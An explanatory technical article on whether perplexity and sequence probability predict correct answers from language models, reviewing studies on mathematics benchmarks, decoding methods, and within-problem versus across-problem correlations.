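# Perplexity as a predictor of correct answers and of data quality in language models

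## What perplexity measures and how it is used to judge answers

Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts a piece of text. The model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Text has low perplexity if the model assigns high probabilities to the tokens that actually follow. Frederick Jelinek and colleagues at IBM introduced the measure in the 1970s for speech recognition.

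Perplexity is attractive today mostly because computing it requires only one pass of the model over the text and no answer key. Someone with ten thousand machine-written solutions to mathematics problems, and nobody to mark them, can rank them by perplexity and keep the best-ranked half. Whether that half contains more correct solutions than the other depends a good deal on which texts one compares.

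### From token probabilities to perplexity

Take a prompt and a text of $n$ tokens that follows it. The model gives the $k$-th token a probability $q_k$, which depends on the prompt and on all the tokens before it. Multiplying these gives $P$, the probability of the whole text. The product soon becomes too small for a computer to store accurately, so in practice people add logarithms instead, as Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in the textbook chapter *N-gram Language Models*, explain. The sum is the sequence log-probability:

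$$\log P = \log q_1 + \log q_2 + \dots + \log q_n$$

Dividing by the number of tokens and flipping the sign gives the log-perplexity, the average surprise per token. Perplexity is its exponential:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{\log P}{n}\right)$$

All logarithms here are natural. The sum excludes the prompt's tokens, which serve only as context. A perplexity of 1 means the model predicted every token with certainty, and perplexity has no upper limit.

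Jurafsky and Martin illustrate the scale with a toy language of three words, red, green and blue. A model that gives each word a probability of one third has perplexity 3 on any text, as if it were choosing among three equal options at every step. A second model gives red a probability of 0.8 and the other two 0.1 each. Its perplexity is 1.89 on the text "red red red red blue", which is better than the first model's 3. On a text containing only "blue", its perplexity rises to 10, much worse than the first model's, because it assigns most of the probability to a word that never appears.

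### Why length changes the ranking

Sequence log-probability and perplexity use the same token probabilities, but they can rank two answers in opposite order. If a model gives every token of a ten-token answer a probability of 0.8 and every token of a forty-token answer a probability of 0.9, the shorter answer has the higher log-probability, but the longer answer has the lower perplexity.

| | Short answer | Long answer |
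|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 10 | 40 |
| Probability of each token | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Sequence log-probability | −2.23 | −4.21 |
| Probability of the whole text | 0.107 | 0.015 |
| Log-perplexity | 0.223 | 0.105 |
| Perplexity | 1.25 | 1.11 |

The short answer is about seven times as probable as the long one, but the long one has the lower perplexity. Both rankings are correct because they measure different things. Total probability measures how likely the model was to produce exactly this text, and each extra token lowers it by multiplying it by a number below one. Perplexity removes that penalty, which is why people use it to compare texts of different lengths. However, padding an answer with predictable tokens lowers its perplexity. For example, restating the question at the end of the short answer might add ten tokens with probability 0.99 each, which would reduce its perplexity from 1.25 to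 1.12 without improving the answer.

Papers sometimes write "perplexity" where they mean total probability, so readers have to check which quantity a paper uses. Zhou, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *A Theoretical Study on Bridging Internal Probability and Self-Consistency for LLM Reasoning*, analyze a method they call perplexity, but their formula uses the probability of the whole solution without dividing by its length. Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, use log-perplexity, which ranks texts in the same order as perplexity. Zenn and Geiping (2026), in *When are likely answers right?*, use total log-probability and call it that. Length still enters their comparison of text-generation methods, because the software they used for beam search divides by length. Beam search extends several candidate texts in parallel and keeps the most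 probable ones. They suspect the division by length is why it produced less probable texts than their baseline.

### Which model does the scoring

A text's perplexity is always measured under a particular model. It reflects the model's confidence if that model also wrote the text, and otherwise how predictable the text is to a model that didn't write it.

Researchers often compute perplexity with a different model from the one being tested because developers of commercial systems do not always expose the probabilities that the calculation needs. Cui, He and colleagues (2025), in *Stepwise Perplexity-Guided Refinement for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Large Language Models*, could not compute perplexity with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, so they used Meta's open model LLaMA3 and compared the result with the accuracy of both models. A correlation between one model's perplexity and another's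 accuracy shows that text the first model predicts easily goes with right answers from the second, but it does not show that the second model is confident when it is right.

Perplexity scores from different models are hard to compare directly because models split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models give a sentence the same total log-probability, −4. If one splits the sentence into ten tokens and the other into eight, their perplexities are 1.49 and 1.65, though they predicted the sentence equally well. *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark*, a post on the Alignment Forum, covers 19 language models on a standard collection of Wikipedia text and reports distortions from tokenization of up to 21.6%. In their chapter *Large Language Models* (2026), Jurafsky and Martin therefore advise using perplexity to compare models that share a tokenizer. The problem does not arise when a single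 model scores all the answers being ranked.

### Three jobs for one number

People use perplexity to judge answers, select training data and compare models. Good results in one of these uses are only weak evidence of good results in the others, because success means something different in each.

Perplexity is useful for judging a model's answers if low-perplexity answers are correct more often than high-perplexity ones. Testing this requires an answer key at least once. In mathematics, the model usually writes a chain-of-thought solution, which gives intermediate steps and then a final answer. *Implicit Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes this as two stages, in which the model generates the steps from the question, then the answer from the question and the steps together. To check a solution, a program extracts the final answer and compares it with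 the key. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, the solution reads "1 + 1 = 2. The answer is 2.", and the program extracts only the last 2.

The grading program checks only the final answer, a few tokens at the end, while perplexity covers the whole solution, including its steps and phrasing. A solution with faulty steps counts as correct if its final answer happens to be right. The probability of one solution also differs from the probability of its final answer, because a model can reach the same answer through many solutions, each of them improbable.

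Developers also use perplexity to filter training data, which has a different goal from judging answers. They now train models partly on synthetic data, meaning text that other models wrote, and need a way to remove the bad texts. A perplexity filter keeps the texts that score within some range. It succeeds if a model trained on the filtered set does better on new problems than a model trained on an equal amount of unfiltered data. Correctness is a means to that end, and may not be a necessary one. The model may learn very little from a correct solution that it could already have written easily.

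The oldest use of perplexity is to compare models on text they have not seen. The models being tested did not write the text, so perplexity measures how well each one predicts something fixed in advance. Jurafsky and Martin's *N-gram Language Models* reports such a test with three simple models, each trained on 38 million words from the *Wall Street Journal*. One ignored context, one used the previous word, and one used the previous two. On 1.5 million other words from the newspaper, their perplexities were 962, 170 and 109, so more context gave better predictions. The test text must stay out of the training data, or the perplexities will be too low.

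Comparing models by perplexity works if the model with the lower perplexity also does better at real tasks. Jurafsky and Martin say it usually does, but they warn that an improvement in perplexity does not guarantee an improvement in a task such as translation, and they recommend confirming it on the task itself. Raschka, who writes about machine learning, notes that further training can make a model more useful for chat without improving its perplexity on unrelated text. He adds that average perplexity can look reasonable even when the model predicts a few subjects or kinds of token very badly.

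Low perplexity on a correct reference text means that the model gave high probability to something true. But when the model wrote the text itself, low perplexity means only that it gave high probability to its own output, which may be false.

### Correlation and calibration

Most of the evidence on whether perplexity tracks correctness is reported as correlation coefficients, which run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship of the kind measured. Pearson's coefficient, $r$, measures how closely points follow a straight line. Spearman's coefficient, $\rho$, uses only the order of the values. If lower perplexity goes with correct answers, perplexity correlates negatively with correctness and log-probability correlates positively, so the opposite signs show the same relationship.

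The size of a correlation coefficient also depends on whether it is computed from individual answers or from group averages. Zenn and Geiping sort answers by log-probability into ten equal groups, then correlate each group's average log-probability with its share of correct answers. Averaging removes most of the noise in individual answers, so the ten points can lie almost on a line even when log-probability is a poor guide to whether any one answer is correct.

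A score is calibrated if it matches how often answers are correct, so that about 70% of the answers scored 0.7 are correct. The probability of a whole solution is not calibrated in this way. The forty-token answer in the table has a probability of 0.015, but this doesn't mean it has a 1.5% chance of being right, because the probability also reflects every choice of wording. A score can rank answers well without being calibrated, and a calibrated score can be useless for ranking, as when every answer gets 0.7 and 70% of them are correct. Researchers disagree about how well calibrated language models are in general, and Veličković and colleagues cite work on both sides.

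### Why low perplexity might go with correctness, and why it might not

Low perplexity might indicate a correct answer because models learn from mostly correct text, so they should tend to give a correct continuation more probability than an incorrect one. Zenn and Geiping describe this reasoning but call it too simple. If the most probable text were generally the best, searching harder for it should improve the output. Beam search looks for high-probability text, but earlier studies found that quality often fell as the search widened and that the output tended to be repetitive.

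A better version of the argument rests on the variety of errors. A problem may have one right answer and dozens of wrong ones. Even if a model's training data contained as many wrong solutions as right ones, the wrong answers would split their half of the probability among them, so the right answer would be more probable than any one of them.

In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small models from scratch on mathematics problems with equal numbers of right and wrong solutions. In one version of the data the errors were random, and in another a single false rule produced all the errors for a given type of problem. He then compared the log-perplexity of paired right and wrong solutions. With random errors, the right solution had the lower log-perplexity in 87.3% of pairs for a model of 418 million parameters. With the consistent false rule,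 the figure was 49.4%, about chance.

Most of that 87.3% comes from the splitting. When Krestnikov added up the probability of every wrong solution his error generator could produce, the right solution's share was only 56.3%, compared with 50% for a model that simply copied the frequencies in its data. Under the false rule it was 49.7%. Training therefore favored the right answer slightly when the errors were unpredictable, but not when they followed this kind of rule. (One false rule, constructed differently, did lose some probability to the right answer, and he has no explanation for it.) The splitting still helps in ranking answers, but this advantage disappears when the wrong solutions all make the same mistake. When solutions that followed the false rule outnumbered right ones by 60 to 40, the wrong solution won 72% of the pairs, and at 80 to 20 it won 90%. These are small models trained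 on artificial data, but nothing in the mechanism obviously depends on size.

Common mistakes are therefore the main worry. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), in *TruthfulQA*, call false answers that have high likelihood on the training distribution "imitative falsehoods". They wrote 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a misconception, such as what happens if you smash a mirror. The largest version of GPT-3 answered that you will have seven years of bad luck. In one test, instead of generating answers, they computed the likelihood of ready-made true and false ones, which is very nearly the proxy itself. No model did significantly better than random guessing, and the larger models did worse than the smaller ones. The models are old, and the questions were meant to be hard, because Lin and colleagues removed from their first batch the ones that GPT-3 consistently got right.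 The result shows that the proxy can fail badly, but it doesn't show how often the proxy fails on ordinary questions.

They contrast these falsehoods with a plain failure to learn. Asked for 1241 × 123, GPT-3 gave 14812, an error that doesn't reflect any popular belief. The correct product is 152,643. Perplexity would probably be more useful for detecting this kind of error than for detecting a superstition that appeared many times in the training data, because a model that has not learned how to multiply may spread its probability over many wrong numbers.

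Perplexity also depends on wording. Training rewards a model for predicting text, and as Jurafsky and Martin note in *Large Language Models*, it has no way to enforce that the text is true. Low perplexity therefore doesn't show that an answer is correct. Of two correct solutions, the one in textbook phrasing will usually have lower perplexity than the one in unusual notation. A wrong solution in textbook phrasing may have lower perplexity than both, since a single improbable token hardly changes an average over several hundred.

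## Perplexity and accuracy on three mathematics tasks

Cui and colleagues report one of the strongest links between low perplexity and correct answers in mathematics. They wanted models to solve problems in fewer steps, so they needed to know which steps were unnecessary. They expected that removing an important step would raise the perplexity of the model's solutions and make more of them wrong. They tested this on three kinds of problem from the DeepMind Mathematics Dataset: solving a linear equation, finding a derivative, and calculating the difference between two times.

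### The experiment

Models often solve problems more reliably when the prompt includes a few similar problems with worked solutions. Cui and colleagues wrote these examples by hand, using the same sequence of steps in every example for a given task. They then deleted the same randomly chosen steps from all the examples, gave a model the shortened examples, and had it answer new questions. They compared the perplexity of the generated solutions with the share of correct final answers.

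| Task | LLaMA3-8B, $r$ | $p$-value | GPT-4o-mini, $r$ | $p$-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear equations | −0.690 | 0.0272 | −0.860 | 0.0014 |
| Derivatives | −0.997 | 3.37 × 10⁻⁸ | −0.993 | 4.88 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Time differences | −0.850 | 0.0154 | −0.973 | 0.0002 |

The $p$-value is the probability of seeing a correlation at least this strong if perplexity and accuracy were unrelated. All six correlations are negative, so higher perplexity went with lower accuracy on every task.

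A LLaMA model computed the perplexity in both halves of the table, so the GPT-4o-mini columns don't measure GPT-4o-mini's own confidence. (The paper's text calls the scoring model LLaMA3-7B, but Meta released no LLaMA3 of that size, so it is presumably the 8B model in the table.) On linear equations and time differences, LLaMA's perplexity tracked GPT-4o-mini's accuracy more closely than it tracked LLaMA's own. This is easier to explain if perplexity and accuracy both depend on the quality of the prompt than if perplexity reflects what a model knows about its own answers, but the gap could also be noise.

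### What one data point is

Each data point behind the correlation of −0.997 is a version of the prompt, with one perplexity and one accuracy for all the solutions generated from it. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether perplexity can identify which solutions are correct.

Cui and colleagues don't give the number of points, but $r$ and the $p$-value together imply it. The standard test for a correlation across $n$ points uses the statistic

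$$t = |r|\sqrt{\frac{n-2}{1-r^2}}$$

Here is the calculation for linear equations with LLaMA3-8B, where $r = -0.690$. If $n = 10$, then

$$t = 0.690 \times \sqrt{\frac{8}{1-0.476}} \approx 2.70$$

A correlation of −0.690 across ten points (8 degrees of freedom) has a two-sided $p$-value of 0.027, which matches the published 0.0272. Nine points would give 0.040 and eleven would give 0.019. The same calculation implies about eight points for derivatives and seven for time differences. If each point were one of 500 separate answers, the same correlation would have a $p$-value below 10⁻⁶⁰.

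With so few points, the size of the correlation is uncertain. For the linear equations row, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.92 to −0.11. This interval is probably too narrow, because it treats the prompts as independent even though some of them lack the same steps.

A correlation between perplexity and accuracy across prompts doesn't imply the same correlation among answers to a single prompt. Suppose solutions written with the complete prompt have an average perplexity of 1.2 and 90% of them are correct, while solutions written with a damaged prompt average 1.5 and 50% are correct. Across prompts, lower perplexity goes with higher accuracy. But right and wrong solutions from the same prompt could still have the same average perplexity, in which case perplexity wouldn't help anyone pick out the correct solutions from the damaged prompt. The wrong solutions could even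 have lower perplexity. Inferring a relationship among individuals from one among groups is called the ecological fallacy.

The table therefore shows that damaging a prompt tends to raise perplexity and lower accuracy, but not that perplexity distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. The prompt-level result is still useful for choosing between two prompts without an answer key.

Solution length may explain part of this. If shortened examples lead a model to skip routine, predictable steps, perplexity can rise even if the remaining reasoning is just as good. Cui and colleagues guarded against one effect of length by leaving the first generated token out of the calculation. That token can have a very low probability, which would raise the perplexity of a short solution more than that of a long one.

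### Using perplexity to remove steps

Cui and colleagues based a method called SPIRIT (Stepwise Perplexity-Guided Refinement) on this relationship. They reason that if deleting a step barely changes perplexity, the model probably didn't need that step.

To shorten the worked examples in a prompt, SPIRIT tries deleting each step in turn from all of them. After each trial deletion, the model answers a few dozen questions, and SPIRIT averages the perplexity of the model's solutions. It then removes the step whose deletion gave the lowest average, and repeats the process until the examples reach the desired length. The process does not require knowing the right answers.

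Deleting a step can leave a gap in the reasoning. In one example, a class has 40 students, 4 of whom are absent. Deleting the step 40 − 4 = 36 leaves the 36 in the next line unexplained. SPIRIT can instead have a person or a language model merge the two steps into (40 − 4) × 3/4 = 27.

Cui and colleagues tested the method on 500 linear equations, cutting the worked examples from seven steps to four. The table gives accuracy, with the average number of generated tokens in parentheses.

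| Model | All seven steps | Four steps, SPIRIT with merging | Four steps, random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3.1-70B | 99.8% (73) | 99.2% (55) | 94.8% (48) |
| LLaMA3-8B | 82.0% (84) | 71.4% (56) | 57.0% (52) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.0% (69) | 97.8% (42) | 93.6% (47) |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 93.6% (69) | 91.6% (49) | 84.6% (42) |
| GPT-4o-mini | 98.0% (67) | 98.8% (49) | 94.4% (41) |

Four of the models lost at most two percentage points of accuracy or gained slightly. LLaMA3-8B lost more than ten, and with only three steps it fell to 63.2%. The deletions were selected using its own perplexity, so removing the step that perplexity ranks as least harmful to remove can still reduce accuracy. The worked examples may also have suited this model badly, since it scored 86.4% without any, though it used 116 tokens per answer.

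Converting numbers between bases was harder. When SPIRIT cut the examples from twelve steps to nine, Qwen2.5-7B fell from 88.6% to 85.6% and LLaMA3-8B from 62.4% to 60.0%, while both GPT models improved by two or three points. At six steps, LLaMA3-8B fell to 49.8%, and only GPT-4o-mini maintained its accuracy. It scored 96.6%, compared with 95.8% with the full examples, and its solutions shrank from 157 tokens to 109.

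SPIRIT with merging beat random deletion in all 20 comparisons across the two tasks, five models and two prompt lengths. This is better evidence than the correlations because it tests decisions based on perplexity. However, SPIRIT's solutions on linear equations were often somewhat longer than those from random deletion, which may explain some of the advantage.

A second version of SPIRIT shortens solutions in training data. It computes perplexity on the written solutions themselves and edits each one separately. If removing a step leaves perplexity below a lower threshold, SPIRIT removes it. If perplexity would fall between the lower and upper thresholds, a language model writes a merged version, and SPIRIT keeps either the deletion or the merge, whichever has the lower perplexity. It stops editing when even the best deletion would push perplexity above the upper threshold.

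In the published version of the paper, Cui and colleagues test this on 1,200 problems from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics. Their starting model scored 64.2% and used about 367 tokens per answer. After fine-tuning on solutions shortened by SPIRIT, it scored 69.7% with 143 tokens. Random deletion gave 65.6% at a similar length, and removing the steps whose removal raised perplexity most gave 62.3%. Heavier cuts with SPIRIT eventually lowered accuracy, to 60.8% at 81 tokens.

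Fine-tuning evidently also taught LLaMA3-8B to solve linear equations with short answers, although shortened examples in a prompt had not been enough. At the heaviest level of pruning, the fine-tuned model scored 98.4% with 18 tokens per answer, compared with 80.6% after random deletion.

In 30 problems from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, SPIRIT tended to remove empty phrases and repetitions of the question first, then statements of what the solution would do next. It usually merged steps containing calculations last. This order suggests that perplexity is a reasonable guide to which sentences carry information, but that is different from indicating whether the final answer is right.

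The choice of scoring model also mattered. Cui and colleagues fine-tuned two older models, LLaMA2-7B and Qwen1.5-7B, and got better results with training data shortened using LLaMA3-8B's perplexity than with data shortened using the older models' own perplexity. They suspect that a weak model's perplexity depends more on how smoothly the text reads and whether the model can interpret the notation.

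### Other inverse relations in mathematics

Other studies from 2025 and 2026 also link low perplexity, or something similar, with success in mathematics. They compare quite different things, so their coefficients aren't comparable with those of Cui and colleagues.

In *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality*, Prasad, Joshi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Google's Gemma-3 models on GSM8K problems with solutions in 14 styles, ranging from bare answers to computer programs. Styles with lower perplexity before training generally produced more accurate models. Across styles, the rank correlation was 0.82 for the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.63 for the 1-billion-parameter one. (The correlations are positive because the researchers count lower perplexity as better.) But they had discarded solutions with wrong final answers in nearly every style, so the result concerns which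 correct solutions are useful for training.

In some of their results, lower perplexity went with lower accuracy. Adding two, four and then eight irrelevant steps to short solutions lowered perplexity from 3.43 to 3.12 to 2.86, while the trained model's accuracy fell from 26.3% to 21.4% to 11.7%. On puzzles such as rotating a colored cube, higher perplexity went with higher accuracy across all four styles they tried. Bare answers had by far the highest perplexity and produced the most accurate model.

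In *Between Underthinking and Overthinking*, Su, Healey and colleagues (2025) sampled ten solutions per question from two small reasoning models and grouped the questions by how often the model was right. Perplexity fell steadily as accuracy rose in three of the four combinations of model and dataset. In the fourth, DeepScaler on GSM8K, perplexity was lower on questions the model never got right than on those it got right a fifth of the time, which Su and colleagues interpret as possible overconfidence.

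The relationship looks weaker when each problem is a separate data point. In *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?*, Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026) use token entropy, which, unlike perplexity, measures how widely a model spreads its probability over all possible next tokens. On two sets of 500 competition problems, a model's average entropy had rank correlations of only 0.26 and 0.24 with the share of other models that failed the problem, compared with 0.49 and 0.57 for the length of the model's solution. Entropy on the question text may be even less useful. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports an average rank correlation of just 0.07 between this entropy and the model's accuracy over 64 attempts.

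A correlation between perplexity and judged correctness can also be mistaken for one between perplexity and actual correctness. *Rectify Evaluation Preference* (2025) sorts mathematical solutions into ten groups by perplexity and reports that models acting as critics were more likely to call high-perplexity solutions wrong. The paper treats this as a bias to correct, since a critic that marks down unfamiliar wording will reject some sound solutions.

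*The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) tested how well average token entropy separates wrong answers from right ones, using one answer to each of 500 GSM8K questions. The AUROC was 0.724, which means that a randomly chosen wrong answer had higher entropy than a randomly chosen right one about 72% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Keeping only the half of the answers with the lowest entropy raised accuracy from 84.4% to 93.2%.

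*REWIND* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar AUROC of 0.746 across 9,951 answers to 500 competition problems. Pooling answers mixes differences between problems with differences between answers to the same problem, so the paper also compared right and wrong answers to the same problem. The wrong answers had higher average entropy on 88% of the 463 problems that had both.

These averages cover whole solutions. Entropy over the final answer alone may be much less informative. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) reports that, on competition problems, this entropy fell as the reasoning went on and ended low whether the answer was right or wrong.

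## Comparing answers across problems and within one problem

Suppose a model answers a thousand different problems, and its low-perplexity answers are correct more often than the rest. Perplexity may be separating good solutions from bad ones, but the model may also be solving easier problems both correctly and in predictable text. Differences in difficulty don't help someone choose among several answers to the same problem.

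Zenn and Geiping ran the broadest test so far of how a text's probability relates to its correctness. High probability often correlated with correctness across answers to different problems, but usually not across repeated answers to the same problem.

### How difficulty alone can produce a correlation

In this invented example, a model answers 100 easy problems and 100 hard ones, and perplexity doesn't vary within either group.

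| | Easy problems | Hard problems | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity of every answer | 1.1 | 1.4 | |
| Correct answers | 90 | 20 | 110 |
| Wrong answers | 10 | 80 | 90 |

Keeping only the answers with perplexity below 1.25 raises accuracy from 55% to 90%. The filter does this by discarding every hard problem, including the 20 that the model solved, and not by correcting any wrong answers.

The AUROC across all 200 answers is 0.85, counting ties as half, which is higher than the 0.724 and 0.746 that Liu and Ding and colleagues reported for entropy in mathematics. A score can therefore have a high AUROC on pooled answers even when it is useless for choosing between two answers to the same problem.

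Confidence scores can be perfectly calibrated and still not help to choose between answers to the same question. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical model that gets easy questions right 95% of the time and hard ones 5% of the time. If every answer to an easy question has confidence 0.95 and every answer to a hard one has 0.05, the scores are perfectly calibrated, but right and wrong answers to the same question have the same score.

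Some information about whether an answer will be correct exists before a model writes anything. Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, recorded models' activations after the models had processed a question but before they generated the first token. A linear probe (a weighted sum fitted to examples) predicted from these activations whether the coming answer would be right. Probes trained on trivia questions also worked on other sets of knowledge questions, for models with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

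*LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) reports similar predictions for models that reason at length, though the signal was harder to extract. With OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B on its high reasoning setting, a linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.64 when predicting whether the most common of five answers would be right, and a small neural network reached 0.76. A prediction made before the model starts writing is the same for every answer to a question, so it can't help choose among them.

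A filter that discards hard problems is useful when a system can pass them to a person, but it doesn't help someone who needs the model to solve them. Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024), in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, let models decline multiple-choice questions when the probability of their chosen answer was low. A right answer earned one point, declining earned none, and a wrong answer lost one or two. Models that could decline scored substantially better, even though the threshold was set using only 20 questions with known answers.

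### The four comparisons

Zenn and Geiping list 14 models, though they give the total as 14 in one place and 12 in another. Eight are from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, four from its Qwen2.5 family, and two from the Olmo3 family. Half are base models, trained mainly to predict text, and half are post-trained models, trained further to answer questions and follow instructions. The largest have about 8 billion parameters.

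They tested the models on up to 500 prompts from each of six benchmarks:

- MATH500 contains competition mathematics.
- GPQA contains graduate-level science questions.
- HumanEval asks for short Python programs.
- MedQA contains medical exam questions.
- MMLU covers many academic subjects, of which they used abstract algebra, anatomy and astronomy.
- IFEval gives instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words.

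They also compared eight decoding methods, which are ways of turning a model's probabilities into text. Four work one token at a time. Low-temperature sampling makes probable tokens even more likely by raising each possible next token's probability to a power and rescaling the results to add up to one. The other three (top-k, top-p and ε-sampling) exclude improbable tokens.

The remaining four methods, beam search, best-of-N, scalable power sampling and power-SMC, are designed to produce texts with high overall probability. Best-of-N generates N texts and keeps the most probable one. Scalable power sampling and power-SMC approximate a distribution in which each whole text's probability is raised to a power.

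Raising each token's probability to a power has a different effect from raising the probability of a whole text to that power. Suppose a model begins its answer with token A 60% of the time and token B 40%. After A, ten continuations are equally likely, so each complete text has probability 0.06. After B, only one continuation is possible, so that text has probability 0.4 and is the most probable.

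Sampling methods that favor probable tokens don't always produce probable texts. Suppose a model starts with token A 60% of the time and token B 40% of the time. A leads to ten equally likely texts, each with a probability of 6%, while B leads to only one, which is therefore the most probable text at 40%. If the power is 4, low-temperature sampling weights A by $0.6^4$ and B by $0.4^4$, so it chooses A about 84% of the time, and the probability of B's text falls to 16%. Power sampling weights whole texts, which gives A a total weight of $10 \times 0.06^4$ and B a weight of $0.4^4$, so it chooses B more than 99% of the time.

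With these models, benchmarks and methods, Zenn and Geiping compared probability and correctness at four levels.

| Level | What stays fixed | What varies |
|---|---|---|
| Within a dataset | Model, benchmark, method and its setting | The problem |
| Within a method | Model, benchmark and method | The method's setting |
| Across methods | Model and benchmark | The method |
| Within a prompt | Model, method, setting and problem | The repeated answers |

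### Across problems in one dataset

For the comparison across problems, Zenn and Geiping sorted answers by total log-probability, split them into ten equal bins, and calculated correlations from the bin averages. This averaging can make a weak relationship look strong. Suppose each bin holds 50 answers, with 23 correct in the lowest bin, 24 in the next, and so on up to 32 in the highest. If the bins' average log-probabilities are evenly spaced, the binned correlation is exactly 1. But the correlation across the 500 individual answers is only about 0.12, and a randomly chosen right answer comes from a higher bin than a randomly chosen wrong one only about 57% of the time, counting ties as half.

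For Qwen3-8B-Base with scalable power sampling, the binned correlation was nearly perfect on MATH500, positive but smaller on GPQA, HumanEval, MedQA and MMLU, and negative on IFEval. The smaller values call for some caution, because a correlation across ten points falls outside ±0.63 about one time in twenty even when the two quantities are unrelated.

A similar pattern appeared across the other models. MATH500 generally had the strongest correlation, and post-trained models had mostly positive correlations on every benchmark. Correlations for base models varied more and were consistently negative on IFEval, where post-trained models had small positive correlations.

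Zenn and Geiping suggest that the base model's training data may have included few examples of instruction following, or that the model may give high probability to natural continuations that break the formatting rules. If an instruction asks for an essay without commas, an essay with commas is still more typical English.

The choice of decoding method made little difference, though beam search was sometimes an outlier. This agreement is weaker evidence than eight separate experiments would be, because all the methods use the same models and problems. A problem that is hard for a model under one method will usually be hard under another.

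Zenn and Geiping also calculated Spearman correlations from individual answers, without binning. The pattern across models and benchmarks was the same, but the coefficients were less extreme. They can't reach 1, because correctness has only two values. Zenn and Geiping put the maximum at $\sqrt{0.5}$, or about 0.71, but for a large set of answers it is about 0.87 when half are correct:

$$\rho_{\max} = \sqrt{3a(1-a)}$$

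Here $a$ is the share of correct answers. If only 10% are correct, even a score that separates right from wrong perfectly has a Spearman correlation of 0.52 with correctness. The coefficients are therefore difficult to compare between easy and hard benchmarks.

### Changing the decoding method

Zenn and Geiping also tested whether a model becomes more accurate when it produces more probable answers. In their first test, they varied the settings of each method (for example, temperatures of 0.25 and 0.7, and best-of-N with 8, 16 and 32 samples) and compared the two most extreme settings of each.

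Moving toward one end of a method's range almost always made its texts more probable, but accuracy rose in about half of the cases and fell in the other half. No method improved accuracy consistently across models and benchmarks as its texts became more probable.

They then compared the methods, using low-temperature sampling with a power of 4 as the baseline. For each of the other methods, they chose the setting with the highest accuracy, which favors those methods because the choice requires the answer key. Many methods produced texts that were both more probable and more accurate than the baseline's, most often on MATH500, but none beat the baseline reliably across the benchmarks. The power-sampling methods reliably found more probable texts, though these were sometimes less accurate. The token-level methods often produced texts that were less probable but more accurate.

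The abstract on the International Conference on Machine Learning website is more favorable to power sampling. There, Zenn and Geiping write that power sampling often generates answers that are both more probable and more correct than the baseline's, while best-of-N and beam search often generate more probable but less correct ones. The full paper supports the claim about power sampling, provided that "often" doesn't mean "reliably". The claim about the other two methods is harder to reconcile with the paper's results, because beam search generally produced less probable texts than the baseline, and best-of-N was neither consistently more nor consistently less accurate than power sampling.

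A result from the paper's theory section explains how a strong correlation across problems can coexist with no gain from better decoding. Consider one problem, and let $p(s)$ be the probability of a solution $s$. Exact power sampling draws each solution with a probability proportional to $p(s)^\alpha$. Let $c(s)$ be 1 if the solution is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and let $A(\alpha)$ be the expected accuracy on this problem. Then

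$$\frac{dA}{d\alpha} = \operatorname{Cov}_\alpha\big(c(s), \log p(s)\big)$$

The covariance on the right is positive if correct solutions to this problem tend to be more probable than wrong ones, and negative if they tend to be less probable. A small increase in $\alpha$ raises the share of solutions with above-average log-probability, so accuracy rises only if those solutions are correct more often than the rest.

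Accuracy on a benchmark is the average over its problems, so its rate of change is the average of these covariances. Differences between problems don't enter the formula, because decoding can only move probability between solutions to the same problem. In the invented example with 200 problems, perplexity correlates strongly with correctness, but power sampling would change nothing if all solutions to a problem were equally probable.

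### Repeated answers to one problem

To compare answers to the same problem, Zenn and Geiping generated 32 responses to each prompt with low-temperature sampling. They then calculated a separate Spearman correlation between log-probability and correctness for each prompt.

The coefficients were spread roughly evenly around zero, and MATH500 was the only benchmark with an average above zero. A more probable response was therefore about as likely to be worse as to be better, which helps explain why giving probable answers more weight in a vote often fails to improve on a simple majority.

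Some of the spread in the coefficients is noise. Even if probability and correctness were unrelated for every prompt, coefficients computed from 32 responses would have a standard deviation of about 0.18. A strongly positive or negative coefficient for one prompt is therefore weak evidence about that prompt. The averages are more informative because each covers hundreds of prompts.

Taubenfeld and colleagues tested perplexity itself on the same question. They sampled 30 responses to each problem from nine models with 2 to 123 billion parameters, using problems from GSM8K, MATH and two broader reasoning benchmarks. For each problem, they paired every right response with every wrong one. They call the share of pairs in which the right response had the higher score within-question discrimination.

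One score was the length-normalized probability of the response, which equals 1 divided by its perplexity. The right response had the higher score, and so the lower perplexity, in 59.0% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Asking the model whether its response was correct, and using the probability it assigned to "yes" (in practice, the token 1), raised this to 62.3%. Asking it to state its confidence from 0 to 100 gave 56.1%. The stated confidence was better calibrated than the length-normalized probability but worse at separating right from wrong answers to the same question.

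Ding and colleagues found that wrong answers had higher average entropy than right ones on 88% of competition problems. This is much higher than the 59.0% partly because they compared averages over several answers, which are less noisy than single answers. They had about 20 answers per problem. If ten were right and ten wrong, and the scores were normally distributed with equal spread, 88% for averages would correspond to about 65% for individual pairs. The rest of the gap could come from the different models and problems, or from using entropy instead of perplexity.

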